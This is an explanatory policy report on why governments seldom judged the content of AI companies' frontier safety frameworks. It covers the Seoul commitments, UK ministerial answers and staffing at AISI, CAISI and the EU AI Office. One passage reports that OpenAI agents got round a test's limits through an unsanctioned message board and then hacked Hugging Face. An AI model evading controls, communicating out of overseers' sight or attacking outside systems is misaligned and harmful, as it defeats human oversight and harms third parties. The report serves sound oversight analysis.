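# Why governments rarely evaluated the substance of AI companies' safety frameworks

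## What safety frameworks are and how governments came to ask for them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Severe risks are those that could cause harm on the scale of a disaster, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or attacking a power grid on somebody's behalf. Anthropic published the first such document in September 2023, and eleven other developers have since published their own. Governments encouraged this almost from the start. Britain asked companies for their safety policies in 2023, Britain and South Korea announced a set of company pledges in 2024, and the European Union and California have since written frameworks into law, with New York to follow in January 2027. Officials welcomed the documents but have seldom said in public whether the contents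 were good enough.

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, defines a framework as a document that outlines a company's risk management practices and justifies how those practices keep risk at an acceptable level. The justification is harder to write. A company can describe every test it runs on a model without giving any reason to think that the tests, and the company's response to their results, are enough.

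### The parts of a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the fullest inventory of what the frameworks contain. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and it worked with Anthropic on the first framework. In December 2025 it compared the twelve published frameworks and found nine recurring parts, all of which appear in six of the frameworks.

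| Part | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Full elicitation | Tests that try to draw out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection of the model itself against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on what users can get from the model | 12 |
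| Halting deployment | Conditions for withholding a model | 9 |
| Halting development | Conditions for stopping work on a model | 8 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the company will revise the document | 12 |

Developers must first choose which risks their frameworks will cover. Most frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many add the automation of AI research, which could make AI progress much faster. The main developers still tracked these risks in July 2026, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Cohere, a Canadian developer, instead wrote about malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious harms but mostly not the kind of catastrophe the other companies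 had in mind.

For each risk, the company then sets a capability threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering work by itself once connected to the right equipment. The fixed 2021 baseline keeps the "High" threshold from rising as everybody's tools improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* says companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. According to METR, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, which makes it hard to tell what would trigger their safeguards.

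A company tests its model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods: questions that probe dangerous knowledge, long tasks that the model carries out by itself, and uplift studies, which measure how much further people get with the model than with the other tools they have. A careless test can underestimate what a model can do, because a model that fails a task when prompted badly may succeed for a more patient user. Seven companies therefore commit to eliciting their models' full abilities.

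Once a model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards. It can protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model. It can also restrict what users get from the model by filtering prompts and answers or watching for suspicious use. Anthropic took both kinds of measures when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, so it switched on its next level of protection as a precaution.

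The core of a safety framework is an if-then rule that pairs a threshold with a safeguard. Zhang and colleagues credit the general form to the policy analyst Holden Karnofsky, who called such rules "if-then commitments". He argued that people who disagree about whether catastrophic AI risks are near can still agree on what to do if AI gains a given ability. He also thought voluntary rules could serve as prototypes for regulation.

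Meta's framework is an example. Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the frameworks in *Silent Revision* and found that version 2 was Meta's latest. If tests run before Meta adds any safeguards suggest that a model has crossed the company's "high" risk threshold, Meta writes, "we will not deploy the model externally unless we have strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The rule covers only release to outsiders, and Meta decides what counts as strong evidence. The previous version prescribed "Do not release" for a "high" result.

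Under the scheme that Stelling and colleagues use, a company writing a complete rule first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet when the model shows that sign. Finally, it works out how the harm would come about and uses that analysis to show that the sign and the standard together keep the remaining risk below the stated maximum. If the company cannot meet the standard, it pauses. Meta's rule ties a danger to a response, but it uses words such as "moderate" and "strong" where the scheme requires something measurable.

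The pause is also the part that companies have retreated from since METR made its count. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company stopping alone could not solve the problem. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it would delay a highly capable model only while it believed it had a significant lead over competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard on which outside experts grade nine companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided such pledges.

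The people who apply a framework's rules nearly always work for the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the account of how each harm might arise, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Stelling and colleagues looked for an executive specifically responsible for risk, a common post in banks, and found that only Anthropic had described anything similar in detail.

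### The British request of 2023

In September 2023, as Britain prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. Six of them did so on 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Donelan welcomed the policies the same day in a UK Government press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and said that openness was key to public trust. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the page that collects the policies, also lists a seventh company, the smaller American developer Inflection.

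The request was broader than a safety framework and covered nine areas. Some of them, such as testing models, securing model weights and preventing misuse, correspond to parts of today's frameworks. Others, such as labels for AI-generated material and checks on training data, are not among the nine parts that METR found. The if-then rule at the core of a framework came under the area that officials called "responsible capability scaling". The government explained in a paper, also published on 27 October, that a company would state in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and at what level of dangerous ability it would slow or pause its work. So on the day that six companies published their policies, officials had a description of what the central part should look like. The paper gave companies a point of reference but did not set an enforceable standard.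 Its processes, according to the notes to the press release, "do not represent government policy that must be enacted".

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the day before that Britain would set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI's main task was to examine and test new AI models. Its role with the companies' documents was looser. According to the press release, it could take forward "the conversation about safety policies" through research, evaluation and sharing information. The public may have expected AISI to do more. The government released a survey of nine countries with the policies, and in seven of them an AI safety institute was the most popular answer when people were asked whom they would trust with overall responsibility for making sure that AI is safe.

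### The Seoul commitments

The pledges became more specific at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in Paris in February 2025.

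AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the full wording in eight numbered paragraphs. In the first five, the companies promise to assess risks before they deploy a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. They promise to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain how they chose them. They also promise to describe how they will stay within the thresholds and what they will do if a model exceeds one. If no mitigation can keep a risk below the threshold, they commit not to develop or deploy the model. They also commit to keep improving their methods and to check whether their safeguards are adequate. In the sixth paragraph, they promise to adhere to all these commitments and to assign the staff and resources for them.

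The last two paragraphs cover openness to outsiders and their involvement. In paragraph VII the companies promise to tell the public how they carry out the pledges, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still give trusted actors, including their home governments or an appointed body, the information they cannot publish, "as appropriate". In paragraph VIII they undertake to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. The words "if at all" mean a company could satisfy that paragraph by explaining that no outsiders take part.

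Companies should also consider the results of tests by their home governments, as appropriate, and define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. But none of the eight paragraphs gives anyone the job of reading and judging the finished frameworks, or states a consequence for a company whose framework is poor or missing. A footnote says that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but not who would assess this. Another defines an organisation's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. By that definition, the British government, which had done most to gather the pledges, was not the home government of any signatory (Google DeepMind is in London, but Google signed).

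According to the law firm Freshfields, ministers in Seoul from 27 nations and the European Union said they aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the summit in France. Shared thresholds would let officials compare a company's own thresholds with a common standard.

Public bodies could also have reviewed the frameworks. Besides AISI, these include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is the federal government's AI testing body and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, and the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give it their frameworks.

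### Who signed and who published

The original sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

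Not every company met the deadline. An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists eleven frameworks, including a draft from xAI. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared the companies' conduct with the wording of the pledge and concluded that most of the original sixteen had not met every part of it, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something.

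NVIDIA brought the total to twelve by December 2025, which left eight of the twenty signatories off METR's list. Six had published nothing that METR could list: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counted neither. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a framework, and in September Zhu still found twelve developers with a public one. These counts cover only public documents, so they would miss a framework that a company has supplied only to a regulator.

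The twelve documents have also changed. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.0 at the Paris deadline. METR's *Published company policies* showed version 3.4 in November 2026, the seventh new version since then.

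## What evaluating the substance means, and what officials did

Officials can review any of the twelve frameworks in several ways, and people who complain that governments never "reviewed" them do not always mean the same thing. An invented rule helps to distinguish these kinds of review: "We will not release a model that gives serious help with biological weapons until safeguards are adequate." It is shorter than a real company's rule would be, but it has the usual if-then form and is about as vague as Meta's promise to wait for "strong additional evidence".

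| Check | What the official asks about the rule | What the official needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication check | Has the company published it? | The company's website |
| Coverage check | Which items on a list does it address? | The document and the list |
| Adequacy review | Would the risk be acceptable if the company followed it? | The company's reasoning and test methods, and a view of what risk is acceptable |
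| Compliance check | Has the company followed it? | Records of tests, decisions and releases |
| Model testing | How much help does the model itself give? | The model, and experts in biology |

### What each check could find

A publication check takes a minute and gives a yes-or-no answer. A company passes if the rule is on its website by the agreed date, even if the rule makes no sense. Some cases are still borderline, as Samsung's was for METR.

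An official checking coverage needs a list, and METR's nine common parts would do. The invented rule contains a capability threshold of a sort ("serious help"), a condition for withholding a model and a mention of safeguards. It omits when the company will test, how it will protect the model's weights from thieves, when it would halt development and who makes the decision. The official would send back a list of these gaps, and the company could fill them in an afternoon by adding one sentence for each, such as "We will test our models before release" or "We will protect our weights." The revised document would pass the coverage check without anyone yet knowing whether the tests or the protection were any good.

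An adequacy review is much harder, because the official has to work out how the harm might happen and whether the rule would prevent it. A model may be of little use to a trained virologist but very useful to a student, so "serious help" means little until the company says who gets the help and what they could have done without it. The rule also applies only to release, so someone who stole the weights beforehand, or an employee with access to the unreleased model, could use it without safeguards. "Adequate" is also undefined until the company says which attacks the safeguards must withstand and how it will check that they do. The official might conclude that the rule would work against ordinary users but not thieves, or that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. The company might then settle the question with unpublished test results. The official also has to decide how much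 risk is acceptable, which biology can't determine.

In a compliance check, the official takes the rule as it stands, so a vaguer rule is easier to satisfy. If the company's own tests in February showed that a model gave serious help, and the company released it in March with no safeguards, it broke the rule. But if the company had added a filter for suspicious questions and declared it adequate, the official could hardly object, since the rule lets the company decide what "adequate" means.

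Most of the evidence for a compliance check is also inside the company. Wang, Huang and colleagues faced this problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, when they scored sixteen companies on an earlier set of American pledges using only what the companies themselves had made public. Eleven scored zero for protecting model weights, which meant that the researchers had found no public evidence of it. A company with excellent security may have good reasons to say little about it.

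In model testing, government experts question the model about biological weapons and try to get past its safeguards, but they don't evaluate the document itself. A bad result would still count against the company's rule. If the company had called its safeguards adequate and the experts broke them in an hour, its standard of adequacy was too low. A good result proves much less, because the model may not be capable enough yet for the rule to matter, and the next model may be.

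A company can pass one check and fail another, since it might faithfully follow a useless rule or break an excellent one. Officials judge what the framework says only in a coverage check or an adequacy review, so only those two count as content review.

### The welcome of 2023

The British government first responded publicly to the companies' policies when Michelle Donelan welcomed them. Her department named the companies that had published policies but did not say how good they were.

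Officials could have gone a little further and done a coverage check. They described their own paper on safety processes as "a companion for readers of these policies", so they could have compared it with each company's policy and seen what was missing, as outside researchers soon did. The UK Government had some excuse for not doing this in public. It acknowledged that nobody had yet established best practice for developing frontier AI, and it would have been awkward to mark companies down against a list it had called provisional.

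Officials described publication as a beginning. Donelan called the day "the start of the conversation". Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce (which became AISI), said that greater transparency about safety policies was "a first step towards providing assurance" that companies were developing their systems responsibly. That assurance would require at least an adequacy review and a compliance check.

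### The questions about Google

A dispute about Google gave ministers a chance to say how much further they had gone. In late March 2025 the company launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model yet, without the safety testing report that usually comes with such a release. Fortune (2025) argued that Google had broken its promises. In July 2023 the company had promised the White House that it would publish a report for every major release more powerful than the best models at the time, and it had made other promises at the summit in Seoul.

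Three written questions to the technology department followed in the summer. The first, dated 24 June, was whether the secretary of state would talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. The other two, both dated 2 July, were what assessment he had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and what steps he was taking to help ensure that all the signatories honoured their commitments.

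Feryal Clark (2025), in a written answer headed *Google*, replied to the June question on 2 July. Clark, a junior minister in the department, wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". AISI, she went on, was having "ongoing discussions" with all the major developers, including Google DeepMind, about the implementation of their frameworks. She also welcomed Google's recently published framework for giving priority to the emerging risk of deception by AI models, and welcomed the company's plans to publish safety cases. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.)

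On 7 July Clark answered the question about Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same words. Answering it required checking Google's compliance with pledges to governments, rather than with its own framework. Clark did not say that Google had complied, that it had not, or that the department had made no assessment, and she did not mention the model.

She noted that Google had a new framework, which amounts to a publication check, and picked out one risk that it addressed, which is a very small part of a coverage check. Neither answered Google's critics, who wanted to know why the company had released a model without its test report, a separate document from the framework.

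The discussions are harder to classify. Officials who talk to a company about "implementation" may be checking whether it has complied with its promises, advising it on how to run its tests, or listening while it describes its plans. When asked about all the signatories, Clark (2025) gave the same account of the talks in an answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, but left out the lines about Google. She offered no findings in any of the three answers.

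On 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, published their open letter. TIME reported that the signatories included the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and the former defence secretary Des Browne. They wrote that releasing a model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent", and they called on Google to clarify its commitment. The signatories publicly judged a named company's compliance, but they spoke for themselves and not for the government. They objected to a broken promise to report and did not assess the quality of Google's framework.

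### After the Hugging Face incident

By 2026 ministers were answering questions about AI safety mostly by pointing to model testing. In April an MP asked about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan (2026), a junior technology minister, replied in an answer headed *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI had tested more than thirty models. He wrote that it worked closely with companies "to assess model safeguards and suggest mitigations", and that its findings led to changes before release. He made a substantial claim about models but said nothing about the companies' frameworks.

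On 20 May, an MP challenged Narayan more directly in the Commons, asking whether he agreed that reliance on voluntary commitments was insufficient. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records that he first cited existing regulations on AI at the point of use, then new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules about illegal content. Those rules concern what a chatbot shows its users, not a company's plan for a model that could help to make a weapon. In August he went further, telling Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements stopped giving adequate protection, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

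By then the arrangements had met a hard case. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan, who had just become minister for AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) she put four questions about the incident:

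- What did the government think the incident implied for Britain's AI safety arrangements?
- What reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and were they adequate?
- What had the government discussed with developers about preventing systems from escaping controls, and how confident was it that developers tested their models robustly enough before release?
- Did it believe that the voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident", or was it considering new legal requirements?

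Onwurah's question about confidence in developers' testing comes closest to content review, because a minister could not answer it well without knowing how the companies test and judging whether that is enough. But she did not ask whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was good enough to prevent such an incident, or whether OpenAI had followed it.

She asked for a reply by 18 September, and the science minister's reply arrived that day. McDonald (2026) addressed only the other half of her letter, about a conflict of interest at ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. He wrote that the minister for AI would respond separately on AI safety. It is unclear whether Narayan, the minister for AI, has replied or what he said. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to a different committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

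The other committee, on Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, got plainer answers at its hearing on 13 October, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that his institute did not certify models or give any of them a yes or a no. AISI could not block the release of a model it considered dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole regime was voluntary for the time being. So even in model testing, where the British government has done most, its experts can report a problem to the company, but the company decides what to do. They also depend on the company for access, since no law obliges companies to share their models with AISI (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

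The committee opened a long-term inquiry the next day. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said that companies could not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control", according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's subsequent report, *Guardrails for Growth*, came closer to the substance of the frameworks. It found that companies apply different safety thresholds and that each judges for itself whether its systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten critical weaknesses. It wanted ministers to decide what risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence and a new regulator to enforce the result.

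This criticism is of a system in which companies assess their own work, and it would apply even if every framework were excellent. The proposed division of labour does fit what an adequacy review requires, because somebody has to choose the acceptable level of risk before an expert can say whether a company's measures achieve it.

At the end of November, three years after Donelan's welcome, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up part of the idea. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that he wants countries to agree on, including that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. AISI is to publish proposals for new international standards.

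### The United States and other countries

American officials said less about company documents, and some of their work on models is no longer public. Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their 2023 pledges. In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. Five Democratic senators complained in August about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Outsiders are therefore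 unlikely to see what its staff conclude about a model.

After the Hugging Face incident, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI for its logs, and the company sent him an account without them. Casar's reply in September was blunt: "Your response was insufficient." He wrote that the account revealed "significant security errors", including poor isolation of the systems under test. Casar was judging what OpenAI did. To review the adequacy of its written rules, he would have had to ask whether they called for better isolation, and whether the incident would have happened if the company had followed them.

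The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting scheme for AI developers. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. Because every company gets the same questions, a reader can use the answers for something like a coverage check. But companies write their own answers, and publication doesn't mean that anyone has judged them.

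None of this shows what officials in Japan, South Korea, Canada or Singapore have said about particular frameworks. If any of those governments has publicly assessed a named company's framework, that would be an important exception. The EU is a separate case because its AI Office can legally require companies to provide information.

### What may have happened in private

Officials may have reviewed frameworks confidentially, and there is some evidence that they discussed them. The best evidence is Clark's statement that AISI was talking to all the major developers about implementing their frameworks. AISI's staff had published research on what a framework should contain, so they probably formed a view of the documents during those conversations and revealed it at some point. This is an inference, because Clark did not say that AISI had read drafts, asked for changes or told any company that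 its framework fell short.

Narayan's remarks about suggested mitigations are firmer evidence of private feedback, but that feedback was about models. An expert who breaks a model's safeguards and tells the company how to repair them improves the model without necessarily changing the company's rule for when safeguards are adequate.

The government has also said that it does not disclose all of this work. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had tested the latest models from four American companies before release. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities, although AISI tries to publish results where it can. Since officials do not always disclose which models they have examined, they may well not disclose which frameworks they have criticised. The Seoul commitments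 also allowed companies to share details with officials in confidence.

The British record supports a claim only about public judgements, because it is not known whether any official has privately told a company that its framework was inadequate. In their published answers on Google, ministers welcomed a framework and reported talks about it without saying whether it was good enough.

### How to weigh the explanations

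People have proposed five reasons why officials said so little in public. Ministries may have lacked the expertise to judge the documents, or safety institutes may have lacked the mandate. Governments that hosted summits may have wanted as many companies as possible to take part. Officials may have feared that a judgement would look like an endorsement, or found the documents too vague to judge. Officials have rarely explained their silence, so the main way to test these reasons is to compare cases.

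Possible obstacles can be compared by checking whether review happened where each one was absent. If governments failed to review frameworks because they had no technical staff, a public body with plenty of technical staff should have reviewed them. If it did not, something else prevented review, at least in that body.

The rule has to allow for obstacles that occur together. If an institute hires experts but still has no mandate, it may stay silent, and this would not prove that a lack of expertise had never been an obstacle. The most useful cases are those in which only one obstacle changed and the others stayed roughly the same. These cases are rare because a law that gives officials new powers usually brings money and staff as well.

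Private review complicates the comparison because the five reasons do not all have the same implications for it. Officials without the expertise to judge a framework's adequacy could not do so even in private, but officials who feared seeming to endorse a company could review its framework without disclosing the review. If AISI turned out to have been sending companies detailed criticism of their frameworks all along, lack of expertise would become a much less plausible explanation, at least for Britain, and fear of seeming to endorse companies would become a more plausible one.

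## Thin technical expertise in ministries

Perhaps officials welcomed the frameworks without judging their contents because hardly anyone in the ministries had the specialist knowledge to do so. This is a good explanation for the lack of adequacy reviews in 2023, when Britain was still hiring its first AI researchers. It is a poor explanation for the lack of coverage checks, since a small group of outsiders did one in four days. It also becomes less convincing in Britain as the government's own team grows.

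### What a reviewer has to know

To check coverage, an official only needs to know the subject well enough to recognise a listed item under another name. In October 2023, Anthropic had a "Responsible Scaling Policy" and OpenAI was writing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". A generalist could learn from a few days' reading that both belong under the British heading "responsible capability scaling".

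An adequacy review draws on at least four fields, and very few people could cover them all. To review the hypothetical rule about biological weapons, a ministry would want a biologist who knows which steps in making a weapon most people fail at and can say whether the company's tests cover them. A security specialist would judge whether someone could steal the model's weights. An experienced model tester would judge whether the company had drawn out everything its model can do. A risk manager would ask how likely each safeguard is to fail, whether they could all fail together, and who at the company can stop a release.

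In 2023 Matthew Gray reviewed the British batch of policies for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an existential threat. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, he wrote that the policies mostly covered security and safe deployment, which call for different skills. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most serious about safe deployment but doubted that their security was as impressive as Amazon's. He also noted that one company offered at most $15,000 to people who reported flaws in its systems and another at most $20,000, and wondered whether the difference mattered. Both companies would pass a check of which subjects their policies covered, but judging whether either sum would attract skilled people takes a security specialist.

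Governments already employ biologists and security specialists, though often not in the ministry that handles AI. That ministry could borrow them for a review. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's work in 2026, expected CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers jointly with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. People who can test frontier models are harder to find, because AI companies want them too.

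### Staff, money and pay

In the second half of 2023, the British technology department had 14 AI researchers, who worked in the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The team grew quickly after it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

The table compares the AI Security Institute (AISI) with its American and European counterparts, CAISI and the AI Office. AISI's staff numbers and the AI Office's pay and starting budget come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025. AISI's annual funding comes from its website, and CAISI's funding and pay come from the Institute for Progress. A Commission official gave Soares the AI Office's staff numbers, which appear in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*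 (2026).

| Body | Staff | Money | Pay for technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 250, of whom about 90 technical (August 2025) | £66 million a year | Above usual civil service rates |
| CAISI | Less than a third of AISI's (mid-2026) | About $15 million (fiscal 2026) | $195,200, as the think tank's assumption for a new hire |
| AI Office | 145, of whom 38 in the AI safety unit (July 2026) | €46.5 million at the start | $55,000 to $120,000 in recent advertisements (2025) |

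AISI shows that a government can hire these people if it wants them enough. It pays more than the civil service normally does, accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and has recruited Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. But GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures, and security clearances that can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. Money has not been the main constraint. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced a further £120 million for the institute in October 2026.

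CAISI is small but has talented staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that many people credit it with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. The same article puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The difference probably comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, that supplements CAISI's regular $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it.

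Members of Congress have noticed the shortage. At a hearing of the House science committee in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, said that experts in testing models were especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Representative Jay Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need about $100 million a year, although his own bill provided only $20 million. The White House also removed a CAISI director after four days in April 2026, and his successor resigned within months.

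Sources disagree about the size of the AI Office's safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people, two fewer than the Commission official did. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave a figure of more than 40 in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. Virkkunen said that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity specialists are well placed to judge how a company protects its model weights, but less so to judge its tests for biological weapons risks.

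The Commission proposed 38 extra posts for the office, which still depended on the EU's budget for 2027 when Associated Press' *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026) said at the end of July that the office was expanding by 38 people. If all 38 go to the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, which has 34 people, the two units will have 110 people between them. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200.

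Recruitment was slow partly because the Commission hires only EU citizens and has rigid pay scales. Candidates also took other jobs during the months they waited for an answer. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico. In January 2026 the Commission gave the job to Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

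The AI Office has since gained outside help. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society, and they advise on systemic risks and methods for evaluating models. This covers much of what an adequacy review requires, but the panel is only advisory, and it had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By then the office had also found a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, for a post that closed to applications in December 2024.

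Governments had some control over the shortage of experts. The United States has far more AI talent than Britain but spent much less on bringing it into government. The lack of experts in the American government may partly reflect how little it wanted this kind of work done.

### What fifteen researchers did in four days

Even a government with few experts might have been able to evaluate the companies' policies to some extent. The best evidence is a review by outsiders in October 2023, when the British government published the policies alongside its own list of 42 good practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored all six policies against the whole list, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published the results. MIRI was already discussing their ranking on 31 October, four days after the policies came out.

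The team had fifteen members, including AI alignment researchers, forecasters, regulation experts and people who work on language model security. They gave a company 2 points if it met a practice, 1 if it might have met it and 0 if it failed, so a perfect policy would have earned 84. At least two people checked each of the 252 scores, which comes to about 34 checks per person, or a few days' work.

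| Company | Score | Points of 84 (approx.) | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Reporting and sharing information |
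| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security of weights, preventing misuse |

The results were specific enough for an official to use. None of the six companies had met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data, or the practice of preparing for the worst kinds of misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. All six had met the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, and the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too broadly. A ministry could have sent the first finding to the companies and used the second to improve its list of practices.

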